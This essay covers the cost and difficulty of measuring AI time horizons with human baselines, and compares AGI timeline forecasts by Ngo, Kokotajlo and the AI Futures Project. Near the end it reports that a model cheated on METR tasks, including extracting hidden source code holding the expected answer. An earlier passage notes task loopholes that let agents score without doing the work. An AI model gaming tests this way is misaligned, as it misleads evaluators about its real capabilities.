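Writing a task can be cheap compared with timing people on it. One outside contributor built a 20-hour task for METR in less than 20 hours, and spent most of the effort on METR's required format and on recruiting and managing a test player. At $100 an hour, writing the task would cost under $2,000, while paying people to attempt it until three succeeded would cost $12,000 at a 50% success rate. But a self-contained puzzle is easier to write than a realistic month-long project in which early decisions affect later work.

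Tasks also need repairs. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together about a third of the suite. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. If a tester found similar faults in a third of the month-long tasks after people had attempted them, up to $1 million of the $3 million might have been spent on attempts at faulty tasks. A single trial attempt at each task would catch some faults earlier but add a month to the schedule.

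Long tasks are also harder to grade. Graders on GDPval took over an hour to compare two versions of a task that takes a person about seven hours. If grading time grows in proportion, comparing two month-long projects would take about 24 hours. If a system completed 30 such projects and each was compared with the work of three experts, grading would cost about $215,000 per grader at $100 an hour. One grader would probably not be enough, because GDPval's graders often disagreed.

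Testers can save money by using coarser grades, but they learn less. METR's staff graded AI-designed evaluations against a quality bar. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. These grades show improvement, but a forecaster cannot calculate a growth rate from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

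Testers pay for the human attempts once, but they have to run the AI attempts again for every new model. METR let each model spend up to $10,000 on the NanoGPT speedrun. If each attempt at a month-long task cost that much and every model made eight attempts at each of 30 tasks, testing a single model would cost $2.4 million. After two models, the AI attempts would have cost more than the human ones. Testers could make fewer attempts per task, but the results would be noisier. METR already has trouble keeping up with new models and warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or cause it to skip some releases.

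Leaks could make the investment worthless. If the tasks or their solutions get into training data, a model may pass by reproducing a memorized answer, and the human times no longer show how hard the task was for the model. A tester with a $3 million suite has a strong reason to keep it secret, but secrecy makes errors harder to find. Nguyen and Fithian could reanalyse METR's results only because METR had released the data. One compromise is to publish the tasks once the best models pass nearly all of them.

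### The race between measurement and progress

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a month-long human attempt lasts more than a quarter of that doubling time. During a year-long attempt, the horizon would grow about tenfold.

Testers can shorten the schedule by paying for more attempts at once. Suppose six people attempt each month-long task at the same time, and each has a 50% chance of success. At the end of the month, about a third of the tasks will have fewer than three successes and need a second round. With nine people per task, that share drops to 9%, but the first round costs $4.5 million instead of $3 million.

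The work before and after the attempts also takes time. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026, and its progress report for December to February already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. The next large update came almost ten months after the release. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown about 6.5-fold by then.

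People can attempt long tasks before any AI system can do them, so testers can prepare in advance. How early they need to start depends on the preparation time and the doubling time. If preparation takes m months and the horizon doubles every d months, a suite of tasks of length L will be ready in time only if work starts while the horizon is no longer than:

L / 2^(m/d)

Suppose a month-long suite takes six months to prepare and a year-long suite takes 18. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, work on the first must start before the horizon passes 53 hours, and work on the second before it passes 62 hours. These thresholds are close because the extra preparation time for the year-long suite nearly equals the extra time models need to reach year-long tasks. If GPT-6 Astra can already do tasks that take a person a working week, a tester who wants either suite ready in time should start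 soon. Slower progress would leave more time to prepare.

A task suite that is finished late cannot always be used to test earlier models. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in the original series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. METR can still use a person's recorded time years later, but it cannot test a model on a new task once the developer has withdrawn that model. If the month-long tasks take two years to build, testers may never know how the models of 2026 would have done on them.

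### Substitutes for human attempts

The cheapest alternative is to ask an expert how long a task would take. METR relied on such estimates for most of its long tasks. The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November extend the suite to much longer estimated human times. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, random errors will typically shift the average over 26 tasks by only about 15%.

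A shared bias in the estimates does not cancel out, and it is hardest to detect for long tasks. Experts can check their earlier estimates for hour-long tasks against measured times and correct them, but almost no measured times exist for month-long tasks. If every long task took half as long as estimated, AI would appear to be one doubling, or 3.6 months, further ahead than it was. Task writers may also benefit from high estimates if longer tasks earn more money or attract more attention.

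### AI estimates of task length

A language model can cheaply estimate how long thousands of tasks would take humans. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used such estimates for a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and found that horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. The author considered this fairly consistent with METR's original doubling time of seven months, but could not tell how much of one pattern in the results was real and how much came from the AI's estimates.

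If an AI's estimates of task length are all off by the same percentage, the measured growth rate doesn't change. METR corrected an error of this kind when it raised AI estimates of effort on the speedrun by 58%. But an AI that avoids extreme answers would make growth look slower than it is. Suppose one task takes 32 times as long as another, but the AI estimates only 16 times. Five doublings over 20 months would then be measured as four, and the doubling time would appear to be five months instead of four.

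AI estimates of how long tasks take people could also be circular. A model may give long estimates for tasks it has trouble with. Task length would then partly measure difficulty for AI, and would seem to predict AI failures better than it really does.

Testers can check estimates by timing people on a random sample of the tasks. Timing people on six of the 30 month-long tasks would cost about $600,000 instead of $3 million, and testers could use the results to correct the other 24 estimates. If single estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, a correction based on six tasks would typically be off by about a third, which is still much better than having no check on a bias the estimates share. Testers would have to choose the six at random, because the tasks that are easiest to find people for may also be the easiest to estimate.

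### Records of past projects

Employers have already paid people to do projects that last months or years, so a company could look up how long a finished project took and give an AI system the same starting material. OpenAI keeps some records of this kind, and reports that documented workweeks in safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. To compare AI with people on single tasks, OpenAI would need to record the hours spent on each project, the result and who worked on it.

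Such records would usually describe work by insiders, who may need much less time than METR's baseliners. They may also leave out abandoned projects, and this would make long work look quicker and more reliable than it is. Calendar time is a poor guide to effort, since a project that took three months may have involved two weeks of work. For public projects, the AI may have seen the solution in training.

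A tester can avoid the last problem by using unpublished work. The Princeton-led test of open-ended research used two unpublished AI papers, so the testers got months of human work at no extra cost. Companies could do the same with projects that are just starting, by having an AI system work on each one separately from the human team. The main difficulty would be persuading the team to record its time and review a second version of its project.

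### Horizons without new long tasks

One can also estimate a model's time horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. Naam describes how Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method requires no new human attempts, but it assumes that the past relationship between the index and the time horizon still holds. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the old suite cannot confirm the estimate.

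Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed spreading the cost of human attempts across the field. He wants every benchmark to include human baselines, at least for a statistically significant sample of its tasks. Benchmark makers would report how skilled these people were, how long they took and the market price of their time. Anyone who tested a model would report how long it took and how much it cost to run. Every benchmark could then provide time horizons, and researchers could combine the results.

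The proposal would greatly increase the number of measured tasks, but most of the new ones would probably be short, even though long tasks are scarcer, because most benchmark makers can afford to hire people for an hour more easily than for a month. Combining benchmarks would also mix results from people with different skill levels who worked under different rules. If one benchmark used specialists and another used generalists who took three times as long, the same model's horizon could differ by a factor of three between them. Reporting the baseliners' skill would let researchers adjust for this, but only if enough specialists and generalists had attempted some of the same tasks.

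### Whether cost has kept t-AGI out of use

Cost does not explain why nobody has measured t-AGI at short time limits. If each of the 44 occupations in GDPval needed as many attempts as the single field in the table, the pay for one-minute tasks would come to about $13,000. Hiring people and explaining the tasks would cost far more, but the total would still be small for an AI company.

The cost for 44 occupations rises to about $790,000 for one-hour tasks and $6.3 million for eight-hour tasks. OpenAI has already paid for something close to the eight-hour version, since GDPval's tasks represent more than 9,000 hours of professional work. But GDPval did not produce a value of t, because it set no time limits and there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks for checking whether its occupations fairly represent most of them.

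Measuring humans in 44 occupations would cost about $130 million for month-long tasks and about $1.6 billion for year-long tasks. These totals exclude grading and AI attempts, and doctors and lawyers would often cost more than $100 an hour. A large company could afford month-long tasks in a single field, which would cost about $3 million. In October 2026, the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of use consumed $23,000 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, which would add up to $3 million in about 130 days. A study with year-long tasks in every field would be far larger than any human baseline study so far, even if everyone agreed on the tasks.

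That expense is harder to justify without an agreed list of tasks. A company could spend $130 million testing its own choice of tasks, and critics could still reject the resulting value of t because they would have weighted law or nursing differently. METR's software suite avoids much of this argument by covering a narrower range of work, and its results are useful to people who care mainly about software and AI research. Agreeing on a list would cost very little compared with a year of expert work, and testers could start using it with one-hour tasks.

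## Forecasts stated in units of t

Few human baselines cover month-long tasks, but forecasters can estimate when AI will manage such work by extending a trend from shorter tasks. Ngo did this by intuition in May 2023, before METR had published any time horizons. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He also made ten predictions for the end of 2025, each with a probability above 50%.

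Most of his own estimates were closer to two years than to the 2.75 years this deadline allowed. He added the extra time because he expected other people to apply different standards. If his probabilities were only slightly above 50%, he should have expected several of the ten to fail.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

The prediction closest to Ngo's scale was that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. This was almost certainly false at the deadline. In December 2025, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* reported that the best model METR had tested, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on software tasks. Earlier that year, METR had found that horizons for on-screen computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio still held, the model would have failed about half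 of the on-screen tasks that take a person two to four minutes. Even in software, METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5 implies that the model failed about one in eight ten-minute tasks.

However, the word "any" makes the prediction much stricter than Ngo's definition, because a single task that people still do better would refute it. The prediction's failure therefore doesn't rule out a 10-minute AGI in 2025.

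Ngo also expected AI to design, code and distribute whole apps by itself, except for the most complex ones. This was probably true for simple apps, given horizons of nearly three hours on software. Ngo didn't specify how complex the apps had to be, so a strict judge could disagree. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. This is weak evidence that AI can build apps by itself, because many customers supervise the agent closely.

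He was right that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at plans over several days. No model that METR had tested by then had a 50% horizon of even one working day. The Princeton-led test of 2026 also supports his prediction, since agents with six days to answer a research question never fundamentally changed their approach after the first day.

Ngo predicted that AI would be better than any human at writing down plans in many domains. He explained that AI's business plans would be better than any individual's, averaged over all the businesses that had hired the consultancy McKinsey. The prediction is very hard to test because a company cannot follow two plans from the same starting point. Experts could rate the plans on paper, but as Ngo remarked, the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

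He also predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers. Journal editors could test this by ranking reviews without knowing who wrote them, but they might prefer a fluent review that missed a fatal error in the paper. The closest evidence comes from METR's November 2026 tests, in which models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. If models still fell short then, they had probably not overtaken most philosophy reviewers eleven months earlier. Reviewing in other fields may depend more on checking calculations, which AI does well.

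Whether the prediction about award-winning short stories and "publishable" 50,000-word books comes true depends almost entirely on what counts as award-winning or publishable. On a loose reading, Racter's book was already publishable in 1984, and anyone can self-publish. A fairer test would be to send AI and human manuscripts to editors who did not know which were which. Readers of Ngo's post set up prediction markets on his claims, but each market resolves only the version of the claim that its creator wrote into the rules.

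Ngo's central forecast, 1-hour AGI within a couple of years, is still untested. Several models had time horizons above an hour on software tasks by mid-2025, but nobody has given experts in a fair sample of fields one hour per task and compared their work with an AI's.

### Ngo's constant rate and Kokotajlo's accelerating one

In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo asked Ngo how long it would take for AI to act coherently towards goals over several days, at least as well as a typical professional. Ngo gave what he called a very haphazard estimate. He took AI to be at one second, counted a day as 10,000 seconds, and assumed that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. Reaching a day would take four tenfold increases, or six years, so he estimated that coherence over multiple days was six to seven years away.

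Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then speed up. He drew up a table with his own guesses for t beside a version of Ngo's, both in seconds:

| Year | Ngo's rate | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinite |

The column for Ngo reaches his 10,000-second day in 2029 and ends at a million seconds in 2032. Kokotajlo gave two reasons for expecting growth to speed up. He thought AI systems that were very good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a little more training to generalise to much longer ones. He also thought such systems could do a large part of AI research, which would bring the next increase sooner and let them do even more of the research. He therefore expected the step from 2,000 to 10,000 seconds to take less than a year, and everything else to follow quickly.

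Kokotajlo regretted that his view and Ngo's would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late". Their guesses for 2025 differ by a factor of four, but in the earlier example, three reasonable ways of weighting the same tasks gave values of t that differed by a factor of eight. So even a careful measurement of t at the end of 2025 might not have shown who was closer. Kokotajlo proposed watching whether AI research was speeding up, which does not require a value of t.

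His entry for 2026 was probably too high by his own standard, which required AI to do "pretty much all" relevant intellectual tasks lasting up to 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. Naam estimated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on OpenAI's own research tasks when the tasks were 16 minutes long. If that is about right, they failed more than a fifth of the half-hour tasks.

### What Ngo's rate gives for November 2026

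A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so growth of tenfold every 18 months means a doubling time of 18 / 3.32, or about 5.4 months. For a doubling time of d months, the growth factor over one year is:

2^(12/d)

The table converts the main rates.

| Rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original trend | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
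| Ngo, 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.6-fold | 18 months |
| Reported for METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 12 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

At Ngo's rate, t grows about 215-fold in the 42 months from May 2023 to November 2026. That takes it from one second to about 3.6 minutes, or from one minute to about 3.6 hours, depending on the starting point.

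The forecast depends heavily on its starting point, and Ngo used two. From one second, a 1-hour AGI would arrive in 2028, more than five years after the post. From one minute, it would take about two years and eight months, which is closer to the "couple of years" he gave in the post. He also said that he could probably be persuaded to double or halve the 1.5 years. Starting from one second, that puts the value for November 2026 anywhere between 15 seconds and 13 hours, a range compatible with nearly any result except a complete stall or explosive progress.

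Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is 11 times 3.6 hours and almost 700 times 3.6 minutes. METR's horizon covers mostly software, whereas t covers most cognitive work, so these ratios alone don't show that Ngo was far too cautious. If the gap between software and on-screen work was still 40- to 100-fold, a working week in software would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour of on-screen work, which is within Ngo's range.

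The two scales also differed at the start, since METR's estimate for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes, longer than either of Ngo's starting points. Growth rates are a better comparison because a constant ratio between the scales does not affect them. The software horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 40 hours in the 42 months between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which is 9.4 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. At Ngo's rate, it would have reached about 13 hours. His rate was therefore too low for software, by a factor of about three over three and a half years, if the second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra is right and METR's change of tasks did not distort the comparison. His rate for t could still have been too high if other fields advanced more slowly.

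### From a trend line to a date

Forecasters now usually start from METR's horizons instead of guessing t. They fit a trend, choose the horizon at which they think AI could take over some job, and read off the date when the trend gets there. If the current horizon is h, the required horizon is H and the doubling time is d, the wait is:

d × log₂(H / h)

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* assumes a doubling time of four months, the rate since 2024, and forecasts AI systems that can do one month (167 working hours) of software work with little context by the end of 2027. The post jokingly calls its extrapolation to 2030 irresponsible.

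*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and expects the horizon to reach a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. These dates fit a seven-month doubling time if tasks are measured in calendar time, with 168 hours in a week. If they are measured in working hours, the same trend would reach a 40-hour week in early 2027, a month in 2028 and a year in 2030. The report on GPT-6 Astra puts the 40-hour week a few months earlier.

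Cheating can also make the current horizon uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A model that copies the answer has not beaten an expert in Ngo's sense, so it seems right to count these attempts as failures. But the model might have been able to solve some of these tasks without cheating, in which case counting them as failures underestimates its horizon.

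### Choosing the required horizon

To choose H, a forecaster mostly has to make a judgment about a job. AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, used H to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups in AI research before that point.

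By April 2026, the group had moved its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

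The simple calculations below show how much each choice matters. They start from an 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026, roughly the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and assume a constant doubling time and a working year of 2,000 hours. The resulting dates are not the group's forecasts.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2029 |
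| 1 year | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 3 years | Autumn 2029 | Early 2031 | Mid-2032 |

Changing both of Kokotajlo's numbers brings the date forward by 22 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 13 to 16 of those months, depending on which number changes first. Cutting the requirement by two thirds removes about 1.6 doublings, while a shorter doubling time speeds up all nine or ten that remain. It is unsurprising, then, that Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the group reports a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo.

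His median of mid-2028 is earlier than the table's spring 2029. In the group's model, progress speeds up as AI automates research, so the doubling time shortens. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-year horizon then arrives after about 24 months instead of 36, and the three-year horizon arrives only two or three months later. On this assumption, the forecast depends much more on the rate of acceleration than on the required horizon. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, which is how a table like Kokotajlo's can go from 2,000 seconds to infinity in a year.

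By August 2026, the group was unsure which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They added two other ways of estimating its arrival, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

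Uplift has an advantage over the time horizon because the required level follows more directly from the job. But the calculation also needs a current value for uplift, and estimates varied widely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study of developers, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. Replacing 2 with 1.04 in the same calculation gives spring 2030, and replacing it with 4 gives autumn 2027.

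All three methods gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland then weighed the methods together with other evidence and gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, respectively. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much earlier dates. They expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance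 that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, a combination of benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

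The post then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Linear growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
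| Exponential growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

None of the simple extrapolations uses a time horizon. The earliest dates depend on research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and research directions. In the median run of the full model that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Ten days after the post, METR reported that its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Those tests used public models, and Anthropic's internal models may be better, but the result is hard to reconcile with AI having a median researcher's taste.

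The public can check little of the evidence for the speed-up. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI could be anything from 1.24-fold to 2.6-fold. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because of the urgency and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

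The speed-up does support one part of Kokotajlo's 2023 argument, that AI would begin to accelerate AI research well before it could do everything. It is also relevant to choosing a required horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, guessed that AI companies would get a roughly twofold speed-up once horizons reached six months. METR found a speed-up close to that when the best public model had a reported horizon of about a working week. Anthropic was using stronger unreleased models, but their horizons would have to be about 25 times as long as the public model's for the guess to be right.

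### The case for a plateau

*METR Time Horizons* argued that the fast growth since 2024 would probably be temporary. It attributed much of this growth to reinforcement learning, which AI companies had expanded rapidly from a small base. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computing budget does fifty times as much of it without a larger budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget. The essay forecast that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still have left horizons about ten times as long as the older trend implied.

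The longer-term problem raised in the essay was the cost of chips. Companies improve AI partly by buying more chips each year, and continuing to increase purchases at the same rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

A stronger version of the argument is that horizons will level off altogether. A forecaster can refit METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then approaches a ceiling. But a sigmoid is hard to distinguish from an exponential until it is well on its way to the ceiling. The example below starts at one hour, with a doubling time of four months and a ceiling of 32 hours.

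| Months from the start | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 16.3 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 21.6 hours |

After 16 months, when the sigmoid is a third of the way to its ceiling, it differs from the exponential by less than a factor of 1.5. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a single estimate that uncertain could not distinguish the two curves. A good fit to either curve would be weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists. The tests can also create a false plateau once horizons approach the length of the longest tasks.

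Commenters on the essay saw signs that growth in the 80% horizons was slowing. One thought growth had returned to its earlier, slower rate in 2025, after o3, as reinforcement learning began to use a significant share of computing power. The four-hour horizon later reported for Mythos Preview does not fit that rate well, since Opus 4.5 had managed only 27 minutes on the original suite.

The 50% horizons did not level off in 2026 either. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. Doubling every seven months from there would give 24 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every four months would give 40 hours, about the working week that Faisal reports. There is also no sign of a return to the older rate, since the reported doubling time is 3.6 months. A sigmoid with its ceiling at 20 hours is no longer plausible, but one with a ceiling of several hundred hours would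 so far look almost the same as an exponential.
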